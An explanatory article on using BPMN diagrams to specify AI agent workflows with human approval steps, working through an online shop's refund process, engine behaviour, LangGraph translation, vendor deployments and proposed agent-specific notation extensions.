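# BPMN as a shared language for specifying AI agent workflows with human approval steps

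## How BPMN describes work and a human approval

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is a standard for drawing business processes. A BPMN diagram looks like a flowchart with more symbols. It shows the steps in a piece of work, who does them, in what order, and what happens when something goes wrong. The diagram has an underlying file that software called a process engine can run. The engine presents tasks to people, calls other programs and records every step.

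Organisations have drawn and automated routine work this way for about two decades, and some now hand parts of that work to AI agents. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose its next actions and calls tools, such as an order database or a mail program, to carry them out. Two groups then need to agree on what the agent may do alone and when a person must approve. These are the domain experts, who know the work but have no training in programming or process modelling, and the developers who build the agent. BPMN is an obvious candidate for recording that agreement because its makers designed it for both kinds of reader.

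### Origins and stated purpose

According to the introductory text *Business Process Model and Notation*, an industry group called the Business Process Management Initiative (BPMI) released the first version of BPMN in May 2004 and was absorbed by the Object Management Group (OMG) on 6 February 2006. OMG is a non-profit consortium of software vendors, users, government agencies and universities that maintains computing standards. It adopted the notation in February 2006, under the slightly different name used in its *Business Process Modeling Notation (BPMN) Specification* (2006).

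The version in use today is 2.0, which OMG published around the start of 2011. It came with exact rules for how each symbol behaves when software runs the process, and with a file format for moving models between vendors' tools. The revision 2.0.1 from OMG (2013) is also the international standard ISO/IEC 19510:2013. The latest revision, 2.0.2, is OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (January 2014). The current text is almost thirteen years old and was not written with language-model agents in mind.

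The first page of OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN)* (2011) gives the primary goal as a notation "readily understandable by all business users", from the analysts who draft a process to the developers who implement it and the business people who manage and monitor it. OMG argues that languages for executing processes suit machines, and that programmers can follow a complex process written in one but managers can't. Business people already sketch their work as flowcharts, so BPMN was meant to link a flowchart to an underlying executable format, letting business people and programmers work from one model.

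BPMN is designed to be understood by business readers, but experiments are needed to show whether they do understand the diagrams. The formal submitters were mostly software companies, including IBM, Oracle and SAP. OMG also lets modellers use the same symbols for two kinds of process, which can look identical on the page. An executable process contains everything an engine needs to run it. A non-executable process documents the work at whatever level of detail the modeller chooses, and typically omits the formal conditions.

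### The refund process, symbol by symbol

For example, an online shop might receive refund requests by email. An AI agent reads each request, checks the order and proposes a refund. A clerk must approve any refund over €200, and if the clerk has not answered within 24 hours, the case goes to a supervisor.

The process begins when a request arrives. BPMN uses circles for events, which are things that happen rather than work that somebody does. A start event has a thin outline, an intermediate event a double one, and an end event a thick one. An envelope inside the start event means that a message starts the process.

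BPMN draws each piece of work as a rounded rectangle. If the modeller does not break it down further, it is a task. The agent's three tasks in the refund are "Read request", "Check order" and "Propose refund". Solid arrows, called sequence flow, connect the tasks and show their order.

A large rectangle, called a pool, encloses all this and represents one participant, the shop. The customer has a second pool, which stays empty because the shop doesn't know or need to know how customers write their complaints. A dashed arrow, called a message flow, runs from the customer's pool to the start event. Sequence flow cannot cross the edge of a pool, and message flow can only connect things in different pools. Horizontal bands called lanes sort the tasks within the shop's pool. The refund process has four lanes: agent, clerk, supervisor and shop systems.

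An attribute of the task itself assigns it to a clerk, and the diagram need not show that attribute. Drawing the task in the clerk's lane does not by itself assign it. OMG says that lanes "organize and categorize" activities, and it leaves them out of its list of elements for executable models.

#### Who or what does the task

An icon in the corner of a task marks its type, and for a human approval the type matters more than the name. A service task calls a program. The agent's three steps are service tasks because standard BPMN has no closer type. The last two steps, "Pay refund" and "Notify customer", are also service tasks.

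The clerk's step, "Review refund", is a user task, marked with a human figure icon. A person does the work with the help of software, and the process waits for the result. When the process reaches a user task, Camunda's process engine creates an entry in the task list of the person or group responsible, according to Camunda's *BPMN 2.0 Implementation Reference*.

A manual task is marked with a hand instead. A person also does this work, but the engine does not track when it starts or ends. OMG's example is a technician installing a telephone at a customer's premises. In the refund process, an example would be a warehouse worker opening the returned parcel to look inside. If a modeller marks the clerk's review with a hand rather than a human figure, the engine does not track the review and so cannot hold back a payment until it is complete. A casual reader would think the two diagrams meant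 the same thing.

#### Tokens and gateways

OMG defines the symbols' behavior using an imaginary marker, called a token, that moves along the arrows and shows where a case stands. The start event creates a token and an end event consumes it. Tools do not have to implement tokens, but following them through a diagram is by far the easiest way to check what it means.

A gateway, drawn as a diamond, is where a token can take different paths. In the example, an exclusive gateway labelled "Over €200?" follows "Propose refund". Its diamond is either empty or has an X inside. OMG describes this symbol as a question with a defined set of answers, each tied to a condition on one outgoing arrow. The token follows exactly one arrow. The gateway does no work or judgement of its own and only compares the amount the agent proposed, which is in the case data, with the number in the condition.

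The conditions have to cover every case, because the engine raises an error if none of them holds. The pair "more than 200" and "less than 200", for example, would fail on a refund of exactly €200. Modellers usually prevent this with a default flow, an arrow with a small slash across its beginning, which the token takes when no other condition is true. In the refund process, the arrow towards payment without review is the default. This prevents the error, but any case that fails to match "more than 200" goes through without a clerk. A more cautious modeller would make the review the default.

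A second exclusive gateway, "Approved?", follows the review. One arrow leads from it to a refusal letter and the other towards payment. Before payment, another exclusive gateway merges this second arrow with the one from the small refunds, passing on each token as soon as it arrives.

The shop then pays the refund and notifies the customer at the same time. A parallel gateway, drawn with a plus sign inside, turns one token into two and sends one down each path without testing any condition. A matching parallel gateway later waits until both tokens have arrived, then lets a single token continue.

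Confusing the two kinds of diamond can stall a process, even if the diagram looks sensible. If the modeller had merged the small refunds and the approved ones with a plus sign, a €150 refund would stop at the merge, waiting for a second token from the approval path that would never arrive.

#### The 24-hour limit

A boundary event represents the deadline. It is a circle on the border of a task's rectangle, and it applies only while the task is under way. The one on "Review refund" contains a clock and has a limit of 24 hours.

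The circle's outline determines what happens when the time is up. A solid outline makes the event interrupting, so the engine cancels the clerk's task and the token leaves through the circle to a second user task in the supervisor's lane. A dashed outline makes the event non-interrupting, so the clerk's task stays open and an additional token leaves through the circle. The non-interrupting form suits a reminder, where the additional token goes to "Remind clerk" and then to its own end event.

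OMG warns modellers to take care when they lead such an extra token back into the main flow. In the refund process, for example, if the deadline event had a dashed outline instead of a solid one, the clerk and the supervisor would both have the case open. If both approved it, two tokens would reach the merge, the merge would pass on each of them, and the shop would pay €500 twice.

OMG also leaves the boundary timer out of the set of symbols it considers comfortable for analysts used to flowcharting tools. That set contains pools, lanes, user tasks and both kinds of gateway. Boundary timers appear only in the next, more advanced set, so readers need to know more than the basic symbols to follow a human approval with a deadline.

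#### What BPMN means by escalation

When the timer runs out, a token moves to the supervisor's user task. In everyday speech, the refund has "escalated", but OMG reserves that word for an escalation event, which is a named signal that one part of a process raises and an enclosing part catches. The event is drawn as a circle with an arrowhead inside.

Suppose the modeller puts the agent's three tasks inside a sub-process, a box containing a small process of its own, and the order check finds that this is the customer's fifth refund this month. A path inside the box can lead to an escalation event named "possible abuse". A boundary event on the box's edge catches the escalation and starts a second path, on which somebody looks into the account while the refund assessment continues. By default, an escalation leaves the surrounding activity running, whereas a BPMN error always stops it. An escalation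 need not involve a superior. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* does not specify what happens if nothing catches the escalation, and its issue list still has an open request to clarify what may catch one.

Because of this clash, "handover to a human" is the better name for the transfer of a case from an agent to a person, whichever symbol triggers it.

### Three cases

Written as text, with round brackets for events, square brackets for tasks and braces for gateways, the finished process looks like this:

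```
(Request received) -> [Read request] -> [Check order]
                   -> [Propose refund] -> {Over €200?}

{Over €200?}  no   -> {merge}
              yes  -> [Clerk: Review refund] -> {Approved?}
                        after 24 h without an answer
                        -> [Supervisor: Review refund] -> {Approved?}

{Approved?}   yes  -> {merge}
              no   -> [Send refusal] -> (Refund refused)

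{merge} -> {+ split} -> [Pay refund]
                     -> [Notify customer]
        both         -> {+ join} -> (Refund complete)
```

For a €150 refund, the start event creates a token when the email arrives. The token passes through the agent's three tasks, and the agent records 150 as the proposed amount. At "Over €200?" the condition is false, so the token takes the default arrow to the merge and no employee sees the case. The parallel gateway then splits the token into two, one for the payment and one for the notification. The join waits for both and sends a single token to the end event, where it disappears.

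**When the refund is €500 and the clerk approves it**, the token follows the same path to the first gateway. This time the condition is true, so the token enters "Review refund". The task appears in the list of every clerk entitled to take it. At the same time, the 24-hour timer starts. OMG calls these clerks potential owners, and the one who claims the task becomes its actual owner. She reviews the proposal and approves it. The task ends, which cancels the timer, and the token moves through "Approved?" to the merge and then continues as before.

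If the clerk had lowered the refund to €450, the token would have taken the same route, with a different number in the case data. A full approval step lets a person accept, change or reject what the agent proposes, but the refund diagram has arrows only for accepting and rejecting. The clerk makes any change on her screen, and a modeller who wanted the diagram to show it would need to add a third arrow out of "Approved?".

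Suppose a request for a €500 refund reaches the clerks at three on Friday afternoon and nobody picks it up. At three on Saturday, the timer fires. The engine withdraws the task from the clerks' lists, and the token moves to the supervisor's review. The supervisor finds the case on Monday morning. If the supervisor approves it, the token passes through the "Approved?" gateway and the refund goes out.

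A domain expert who asked for "24 hours" may well have meant one working day, but the timer in the model runs for 24 hours by the clock, including weekends. The supervisor's task has no timer, so if the supervisor is on holiday, the token stays there. This failure is at least safe, because no refund is paid without approval. The modeller could just as easily have drawn the arrow from the timer to the merge before the payment, and then the refund would be paid without approval if the clerk didn't respond in time. Both versions contain a user task called "Review refund" with a timer on its edge, so only the arrow leaving the timer shows whether a person has to approve the refund.

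### What the diagram shows and what it leaves out

Each symbol corresponds to a piece of XML, a text format for structured data, and the file holds both what a symbol means and how to draw it, as Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, explain. Here, without the drawing information, is the part of the refund process around the clerk:

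```xml
<exclusiveGateway id="limit" name="Over €200?" default="toMerge"/>

<sequenceFlow id="toClerk" name="yes"
              sourceRef="limit" targetRef="review">
  <conditionExpression xsi:type="tFormalExpression">
    getDataObject('refund')/amount &gt; 200
  </conditionExpression>
</sequenceFlow>

<userTask id="review" name="Review refund">
  <potentialOwner>
    <resourceRef>refundClerk</resourceRef>
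  </potentialOwner>
</userTask>

<boundaryEvent id="noAnswer" attachedToRef="review"
               cancelActivity="true">
  <timerEventDefinition>
    <timeDuration>PT24H</timeDuration>
  </timerEventDefinition>
</boundaryEvent>

<sequenceFlow id="toSupervisor"
              sourceRef="noAnswer" targetRef="supervisorReview"/>
```

Only some of this is visible in the drawing. The timer's solid outline represents `cancelActivity="true"`, and every `name` appears as a label. The engine does not use the gateway's label, "Over €200?", to decide which path to take. It evaluates the condition `amount &gt; 200`, where `&gt;` is XML's way of writing "greater than". If a developer changed that number to 2,000 and left the label alone, the diagram would look the same, but the clerks would see far fewer cases.

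| Part of the model | In the diagram | In the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tasks | Name, service-task icon, position in the order | Which program the engine calls, and with what data |
| "Over €200?" | Diamond, label, arrows, default slash | The condition that the engine evaluates |
| "Review refund" | Name, human figure, lane | Who may claim the task, the form on the screen |
| Time limit | Clock, solid or dashed outline | The length of the wait |

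OMG's own example of an approval, a purchasing process with a user task called "Approve Order", has the same split. According to the text next to the diagram, the diagram does not show how people are assigned to tasks. Only the XML identifies the approver as a regional manager, whom the engine looks up by the buyer's name and country. The conditions at the gateway after the approval are plain English questions, such as whether the order was approved. BPMN permits these conditions, which it calls underspecified, but an engine cannot evaluate them, so even the model in the standard needs more work before it could run.

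The form determines what the clerk sees when she decides. She might see the customer's email, the order history and the agent's reasons, or only "€500" and two buttons. BPMN provides a place for the form, but OMG explicitly leaves its contents undefined. The standard also does not cover an organisation's staff structure or the business rules for judging whether a refund is justified. A modeller can use text annotations, which are free-form notes beside a symbol, to show some of what the diagram hides, but the standard does not require these notes or require that they stay consistent with the attributes.

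### Why an agent strains the notation

The refund model oversimplifies the agent's work by giving it three tasks in a fixed order, as if the agent were an ordinary program. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a component that combines language-based reasoning with access to tools, and stresses that it works out for itself how to do the task it receives. A real refund agent might therefore take steps that the diagram has no arrows for. It might look up the order before it has finished with the email, ask the customer which of two matching orders they mean, or ask for a photograph of the damage.

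BPMN rests on the opposite assumption, that whoever draws the process knows the possible steps beforehand. An exclusive gateway needs its set of answers in advance, and every arrow needs a destination. The modeller of the refund process can respond in two ways. She can keep the three tasks and add arrows for the photograph, the double order and whatever else comes to mind, until the agent has little left to choose and the diagram has become hard to read. Or she can replace the three tasks with a single one, "Assess request", and leave the inside to the agent. (BPMN also has a container for steps in no fixed order, the ad-hoc sub-process, which falls somewhere between the two.)

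A single box accurately represents how the agent works, but it hides most of what a domain expert would want to know. In the software that Fillies and colleagues describe, the model's instructions, the choice of model and the tools it can use are all attributes of the task. If the tools inside "Assess request" include the payment system, the agent can send €500 before the token reaches "Over €200?", and the diagram would not show this.

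BPMN has always included tasks that depend on someone's judgment, such as a clerk's decision, without showing how that person decides. But the clerk has a manager and a login that limits what she can do, and she can make only so many decisions in an afternoon. An AI agent has whatever limits its developers built, and it may handle thousands of cases before anyone reviews its work.

A separate difficulty is that language models are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) makes this point central to its case. In the refund process, this matters most near the threshold. Given the same email twice, the agent might propose €190 the first time, which is paid immediately, and €210 the second, which waits for a clerk. The gateway applies an exact test to an amount that can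 vary between runs, and standard BPMN offers only a free-text note for recording how far anyone should trust that amount.

People draw four conclusions from these difficulties. Fillies and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the modelling tool SemTalk, think standard BPMN is enough. They let the diagram determine when a step runs and the agent determine how, and they keep human approvals as ordinary user tasks. Ait and colleagues think BPMN needs new symbols, because it cannot mark a lane as an agent's, show how reliable the agent is, or show how several agents reach a decision. Others think agents need rules, such as "no payment over €200 without a clerk's approval", rather than a drawn sequence as the starting point, and that agents should be free to do anything the rules do not forbid. Some would drop the diagram and specify the agent's work in program code or plain text.

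## The view that standard BPMN is enough

Those who think standard BPMN is enough rely on the division of labour that Fillies and colleagues propose, in which the diagram specifies when a task happens and the agent decides how to do it. The same argument appears in Scott Logic's *The Rise of Agentic Orchestration*, an article by an engineer who helped add agents to Fluxnova, an open-source process engine that several large banks support. Most other advocates, including Camunda, Flowable, UiPath and Trisotech, sell process engines or modelling tools, so they have a commercial interest in the view being right.

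Their argument starts from what an engine already does. An agent may work for a few minutes, but the process around it can last for weeks. In the bank loan example in Camunda's *Why BPMN (Still) Matters* (2026), the engine waits for the customer's signature, sends a reminder every seven days and lets the offer expire if it gets too old. Some software has to keep track of the case throughout and retry calls that fail. Six months later, it may have to show a regulator which process definition, prompt and language model led to a decision. Camunda thinks that developers who ask an AI to write all this as ordinary code will end up rebuilding an engine piece by piece.

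BPMN also has symbols for much of what AI developers describe as new. Flowable's *Multi-agent Orchestration in CMMN and BPMN* shows how to model the common patterns. A chain of prompts is a sequence of tasks, routing is a gateway, agents working side by side need a parallel gateway, and a "human in the loop" is a user task.

*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for keeping the flow in an engine. The team, from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, turned ten BPMN workflows of 9 to 52 symbols each into agents that received the workflow as written instructions and chose their own tool calls, with no engine controlling the order. In tests of every path, agents built by the team's own system made exactly the required calls, in the right order, in 57.69% of runs. Agents built by two general-purpose coding assistants did so in 48.62% and 38.11% of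 runs. The most common error was leaving out a required call, which in the refund process could be the clerk's review.

An engine could have run all ten workflows without this kind of error, because the inputs and conditions fully determined each path. The language model was GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and a current model would presumably skip fewer steps. But the order of the work would still depend on how well the model followed its instructions.

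### An agent as a single task

The simplest design gives the agent one task in an otherwise fixed flow, like the single "Assess request" box in the refund process. When the token arrives, the engine sends the agent its instructions and the customer's email from the case data. The agent calls tools and reads the results, repeating this until it has an answer. It returns the answer in fixed fields, such as an amount and a reason, and the engine writes them into the case data. The token then moves to the "Over €200?" gateway.

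Flowable recommends fixed fields because they make results more predictable. It also advises modellers to pass the agent only the data it needs, since extra data can distract the language model and may expose private information to an outside company.

In UiPath's tool, the modeller draws the steps first, and the team later connects each one to an agent, a conventional program or a person. UiPath promises "a diagram your stakeholders can read, and your team can run". The diagram can stay the same when an agent takes over a step, but then it may not show who does the work.

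Trisotech's approach makes this problem worse for approvals. In *BPMN User Tasks for Humans and AI Agents*, Gauthier and Ringuette present user tasks that a deployer can assign to a person, an agent, or an agent under human supervision. The human figure on "Review refund" would then no longer guarantee that a person approves the €500 payment, and a domain expert would have to check the task's attributes to find out whether anyone reviews it.

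### An agent inside an ad-hoc sub-process

An ad-hoc sub-process can show the agent's tools, which a single task hides. It is drawn as a box with a tilde (~) at the bottom and contains steps with no required order. In OMG's definition, which Flowable's *Adhoc Subprocess* quotes, the performers of the steps decide their order and how often each one happens. The definition doesn't require the performer to be human, so engine makers have put agents in that role.

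The box needs at least one activity and has no start or end events, according to Camunda's *Ad-hoc sub-processes*. Modellers can still connect some of the steps with arrows where one depends on another. Camunda's *AI agents* describes how an agent works through the box:

1. The token enters, and the engine sends the language model its instructions, the request and a list of the available steps.
2. The language model replies with the steps it wants and the data to use in them.
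3. The engine runs those steps as ordinary BPMN activities, with the usual retries and records.
4. The engine sends back the results, and the language model either requests more steps or gives a final answer.
5. After the final answer, the token leaves the box along the arrow that the modeller drew.

The list in point 1 includes the modeller's description of each step. Camunda's *AI Agent connector* recommends that a description cover when to use the step, when not to use it and what result to expect. A domain expert who writes "ask for a photograph only if the customer reports damage" therefore both documents the step and instructs the agent, although the sentence is in the attributes rather than on the drawing.

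One of the steps can be a user task. If the language model calls it, a question appears in somebody's task list, the agent waits, and the person's answer comes back like the result of any other tool. Human input can also come through events. In a medical example from Camunda, the agent raises an escalation event called "Doctor's Opinion Needed" and waits for a signal that the doctor has replied.

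#### The refund process redrawn

In this design, the refund process looks like this:

```
(Request received) -> [~ Assess request] -> {Over €200?}

Inside [~ Assess request], the agent chooses among:
    [Look up order]
    [Check refund history]
    [Ask customer] -> (Reply received)
    [Clerk: Answer question]

After {Over €200?}, everything is as before:
    clerk's review, 24-hour limit, payment, notification
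```

Suppose a customer writes that her €500 coffee machine arrived damaged. The agent requests "Look up order" and finds two orders for the same machine. It requests "Ask customer", and the engine sends the question and waits. She replies with the order number and a photo of a dented lid. The agent can't tell whether a dent justifies a full refund, so it requests "Clerk: Answer question", and the clerk replies that it does. The agent then proposes €500. The token leaves the box, reaches "Over €200?" and goes to the clerk for review. For a simpler email, the agent might only look up the order.

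The clerk now has two tasks in the diagram, and only the one outside the box is an approval step. The engine creates this review for every proposed refund over €200, however confident the agent is. The clerk's other task is to answer the agent's questions, and the agent decides whether to ask any. The 24-hour limit applies only to the review, so if the clerk ignores a question, the case waits inside the box until somebody notices, unless the modeller adds another timer there.

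A question from the agent can be mistaken for an approval step. In a sample conversation in Camunda's documentation, an agent checks whether a customer is eligible for a credit card, asks the user whether to proceed, and creates the card after the user says yes. The agent creates the card with one of its own tools, and the example shows nothing that would have stopped the agent from doing so without asking.

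In the refund process, "Pay refund" is outside the box, so the agent cannot request it. Scott Logic describes the same arrangement for a loan application in Fluxnova, where the tasks for approving a loan and sending a rejection are outside the agent's box. This may be the design's most useful feature for domain experts, because they can check which actions are inside the box without understanding how the agent chooses among them.

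Some risky actions, such as sending messages to customers, have to be inside the agent's step. The modeller can then replace that step with a short fixed sequence in which the agent drafts a message, a clerk reviews it and the engine sends it. Or she can draw the agent's whole loop, with a user task where a person checks each requested step before the engine runs it, though this makes the diagram harder to read. Camunda recommends its automatic loop for most purposes but warns that it gives "less control over the tool calls". It directs customers who want to intercept those calls to the explicit loop, which it calls the most complex configuration.

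Standard BPMN can also handle some mistakes after the agent has made them. In the medical example, one path books a treatment while another checks the agent's reasoning. If the reasoning is flawed, a compensation event (BPMN's symbol for undoing completed work) cancels the booking, and a doctor takes over the decision. The example also uses Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a companion standard for tables of business rules, to block treatments that the patient's existing conditions rule out. The online shop could use a similar table to block refunds on very old orders. Undoing a refund would be harder, since the customer would have to return the money.

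### Translating BPMN into a LangGraph program

Fillies and colleagues use their tool, SemTalk, to translate a BPMN model into a program for LangGraph rather than run it on a conventional process engine. LangGraph is a framework from the company LangChain for building agents as graphs. Each node in the graph does some work, the edges determine which node comes next, and all nodes read and write a shared record called the state.

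| BPMN element | LangGraph equivalent | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data object | Field in the state | Holds a value, such as the refund amount |
| Service or script task | Node without a language model | Changes the state in a fixed way or calls a service |
| Agentic task (SemTalk's own type) | Node with a language model | Repeats prompting and tool calls until it meets an end condition |
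| Exclusive gateway | Routing function | Tests the state and selects one edge |
| Parallel gateway | Branches that split and join | Starts all branches, then waits for all of them |
| Participant marked as agentic | Separate graph, offered as a tool | Starts its own run whenever an agent calls it |

The "Over €200?" gateway becomes a small function that reads the amount from the state and returns the next node. The function does not use a language model, so the agent cannot bypass the threshold with an argument, though it still supplies the amount.

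The parallel join depends on how LangGraph schedules work. LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called supersteps, a method from Google's Pregel system for processing large graphs. All the active nodes in a round run in parallel, and the next round begins when they have finished. In the refund process, payment and notification run in one round and the join runs in the next. If the payment branch had three steps and the notification branch only one, the join would have to wait several rounds for the payment branch to finish. A translation that didn't make the join wait could mark a refund as complete before the shop had paid it.

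Participants become tools that other agents can call. A participant may have only a language model and some tools behind it, or a whole BPMN process with its own agents, programs and user tasks, but the calling agent uses the same interface either way. For example, the refund agent could call a participant named "Inspect return" without knowing that a warehouse employee signs off every inspection. This makes processes easy to reuse, but a reader of the refund diagram would not see the warehouse approval either. Fillies and colleagues say that such calls create new requirements for authorisation and auditing, particularly when a call can start work in business systems or by people.

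#### How the program waits for a person

SemTalk shows a user task to a person as a dialog, and Fillies and colleagues say that LangGraph's interrupts can pause the program at such points. According to LangChain's documentation, an interrupt saves the state and waits indefinitely. When the person answers, the program loads the state and continues with the answer as the result of the interrupt.

However, the program restarts the whole node, so any action before the interrupt happens again. If one node told the customer that her refund was under review and then asked the clerk for approval, the customer would get the message twice. LangChain recommends putting actions after the interrupt or in separate nodes. A program derived from a BPMN model has an advantage because "Review refund" and "Pay refund" are already separate tasks. LangChain also recommends rechecking outside information after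 a long wait. Over a weekend, for instance, a colleague might have refunded the same order by phone.

The published mapping has no entry for timers or boundary events, and an interrupt has no built-in deadline. The 24-hour limit in the refund process would therefore need another mechanism.

Fillies and colleagues, most of whom work for the tool's maker, say their implementation shows that the approach is feasible, but they report no experiments or measurements. They leave systematic evaluation to future work, including whether the translation preserves BPMN's behaviour for conditions, parallel paths and human interaction, the parts an approval step depends on. Their paper shows how the translation could work but gives little reason to rely on it yet.

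### Reported deployments

R-KOM, a German telecommunications company, uses an agent in production to handle technical support requests, according to its supplier Camunda in *Orchestrating superior customer experiences*. Customers who lost their connection outside working hours could previously wait a whole weekend for a technician. The agent can now diagnose the fault and set up the customer's port again by calling a BPMN process that R-KOM already had. Technicians choose which requests go to the agent and which to people. One developer who had never used BPMN modelled the process and wrote the prompts in under a week.

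R-KOM's average response time used to be eight hours. Camunda says responses are now faster but gives no new average. R-KOM also planned to connect a new ticketing system in spring 2026 and let the agent attempt every ticket in the "customer problem" category, which would remove the technicians' choice at the start.

Camunda reports more precise figures for Payter, a payments company. The consultancy Incentro built Payter's customer service agent on an ad-hoc sub-process. Handling time per inquiry fell from 24 to 12 minutes, and lead time fell by 58%. Camunda (2025) also gives the 58% figure in its report of a talk by a speaker for both companies. These figures come from the vendor and its partner, and they measure speed rather than whether the replies were correct.

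Many other examples are trials. Camunda's *Going from Hype to Impact* (2025) draws its lessons from proofs of concept in banking, insurance, healthcare and telecommunications. In Camunda's 2026 survey, 71% of organisations said they used AI agents, but only 11% of their use cases for agents had reached production in the previous year. Camunda, which sells orchestration software, blames the gap on a lack of orchestration. Flowable's *BPMN is dead, long live BPMN* says that the company's customers run millions of process and case instances a day. That figure shows that the engines can handle large volumes of work, but it doesn't show how much of that work agents do.

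Some of the interest comes from deployers such as NatWest, a British bank that worked with Scott Logic on Fluxnova's box for agents. Patel and Schutte (2026), two of the bank's engineers, write in *Fluxnova* that the aim is to let agents take part in BPMN processes without turning the whole process into "an AI black box".

### Is it only a box around the unpredictable part?

One objection is that an ad-hoc sub-process shows which steps are available but not what the agent will do with them, and that the flow outside the sub-process is still rigid. In *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, IBM researchers Fournier and Limonad (2026) call a BPMN model a closed world, in which nothing can happen unless somebody drew it in advance. Suppose the refund agent discovers that the manufacturer has recalled the coffee machine for a fire risk. The customer needs an urgent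 warning, but the token can only go to "Over €200?".

Fournier and Limonad would keep the engine and the model and add a layer of agents around them. At selected arrows, the engine pauses and calls an agent, which reads written policies and may recommend adding, swapping or skipping tasks. Such an agent could skip "Review refund", so each process lists the changes its agent may and may not make. Fournier and Limonad demonstrate the system only on a small loan example.

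Camunda answers the objection well by saying that the modeller can set in advance what happens inside each step as well as outside the box. In its loan example, the agent talks to the customer and decides when she is ready to apply. Once it starts the application, the credit check, risk assessment and calculation of terms run in a set order, and the agent regains control only when they are complete. The bank can also set how much human review each tool gets. It might begin by reviewing every message to a customer and later review only those that score low on confidence, without changing the agent. The flow outside the box is rigid, but a domain expert who requires approval for large refunds presumably wants a part of the process that no agent can change.

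The reply is weaker when a rule concerns the relationship between steps. Suppose the shop wants the agent to look up the order before it asks the customer anything. An arrow from "Look up order" to "Ask customer" would enforce this, but it would also make the agent ask a question after every look-up, even when none was needed. Flowable accepts that BPMN is best when people know the sequence beforehand. For less predictable work, it recommends Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN), another OMG standard, in which a step can become available once certain conditions hold.

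The engineer at Scott Logic also predicts that BPMN will gain features for agents. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that their models have no explicit way to represent an agent's uncertainty, trustworthiness, or review of its own work, and that processes that need stronger governance may require one.

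## The view that BPMN needs new symbols for agents

People who want to extend BPMN start from the gaps that Fillies and colleagues leave for later. Ait and colleagues want a diagram to show how reliable an agent is, how several agents reach a decision, and whether anyone checks the agent's work.

In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) complain more broadly that a purchasing process drawn in BPMN has no construct for an agent's ability to plan or for its frame, the set of rules within which it may decide for itself. The refund agent's frame might forbid it to ask for bank details by email or to promise money before it has checked the order. An ad-hoc sub-process shows which steps the agent can choose, but rules like these would normally be in the agent's written instructions, which the diagram doesn't show.

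Dumas and colleagues want future notations to have blocks defined by an objective, annotations for guard rails, and patterns for verification. In their position paper, they don't draw these additions or define how software would run them. In their example of human approval, an agent prepares investment recommendations for private banking customers, and an executive has to approve each one before anybody acts on it. A standard user task can already express this approval, so the example doesn't need any of the additions. Guard rails are a stronger reason for a new symbol, because the obvious place for them on a standard diagram is a free-text note. Architecture and Governance's *Rethinking Business Processes for the Age of AI* adds that a process model should leave room to record why an agent chose a particular tool, since auditors will ask.

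### Marking agents, checks and disagreements

Ait and colleagues have gone further and drawn the symbols. Their agentic lane belongs to an agent rather than to a person or department. It has a role (manager or worker in the first version) and a trust score from 0 to 100.

An agentic task can have a marker for reflection, a review of the result that helps the agent improve it. The agent reviews its own work in self-reflection, another agent reviews it in cross-reflection, and a person reviews it in human reflection.

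Where the flow splits, an agentic gateway shows how the agents on the outgoing paths work together. They may vote, debate, keep to assigned roles or compete. Where the paths meet again, a second gateway shows how several results become one, for example by majority vote, by a leader's choice or by combining parts of different answers. If the agents are in different pools, the mark goes on the message flow between them.

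#### A bug report in both notations

The example that Ait and colleagues use comes from software development and involves two people and three agents. A user reports a bug, a reviewer agent checks whether it is real, two coding agents each propose a fix, and a human maintainer makes the final decision. Simplified, a standard BPMN version could look like this:

```
[User: Report bug] -> [Reviewer: Check bug validity] -> {+ split}

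{+ split} -> [Coder 1: Propose fix]
          -> [Coder 2: Propose fix]

{+ join}  -> [Maintainer: Decide]
```

The join waits for both coders and then sends one token to the maintainer. Unless the lane names make it clear, a reader can't tell that three of the five lanes belong to agents. The diagram also doesn't show whether the reviewer checks its own verdict, or what should happen if two fixes contradict each other.

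Modeling Languages, the research group's blog, describes the extended version:

```
Reviewer, Coder 1 and Coder 2 are agentic lanes with trust scores.

[User: Report bug]
   -> [Reviewer: Check bug validity | self-reflection]
   -> {agentic split | cooperation by role}

{agentic split} -> [Coder 1: Propose fix]
                -> [Coder 2: Propose fix]

{agentic merge | leader-driven} -> [Maintainer: Decide]
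```

The token takes the same route as before. The reviewer now rechecks its verdict before the coders start, and a leader settles any conflict between the two fixes.

This is more informative, but the label "leader-driven" doesn't specify whether the leader is the maintainer or an agent. The maintainer compares both fixes if she is the leader, but if an agent is, she sees only the fix it picked, and her approval covers much less. Her decision is an ordinary BPMN task, so the extension adds information about the work before the approval but doesn't change the approval itself.

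### From drawings to software

Ait and colleagues built an editor for their symbols but ran no user study. Modeling Languages listed better governance mechanisms, uncertainty propagation and code generators as next steps. The group has since added the extension to BESSER, its open-source modelling platform. BESSER's *Version 7.10.0* added standard BPMN, and BESSER's *BPMN model* documents a revised set of agentic symbols.

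| Symbol | Original extension | BESSER |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Manager or worker, trust score | Solution, supervision, collaboration or consensus role, trust score, number of identical agents |
| Task | Self-, cross- or human reflection | The same modes, a trust score and, for cross-reflection, the lane that reviews |
| Splitting gateway | Collaboration strategy | Trust score, no strategy |
| Merging gateway | Merging strategy | Trust score and a written policy |
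| Message flow | Collaboration between pools | Nothing specific to agents |

BESSER leaves out the collaboration strategies and instead uses ordinary arrows, written policies at the merges, and links to separate diagrams of how each agent behaves. The group seems to have found standard BPMN good enough after all, at least for showing who works with whom.

Code generation is only partly in place. BESSER's *BPMN Generator* writes a standard BPMN file with the agent attributes added, but omits the details a particular engine would need to run it. BESSER's *Code Generators* covers tools that produce working software from other kinds of model, and the connections between running agents come from the separate agent diagrams. A domain expert who approves the BPMN diagram has therefore not seen everything that determines what the agents do.

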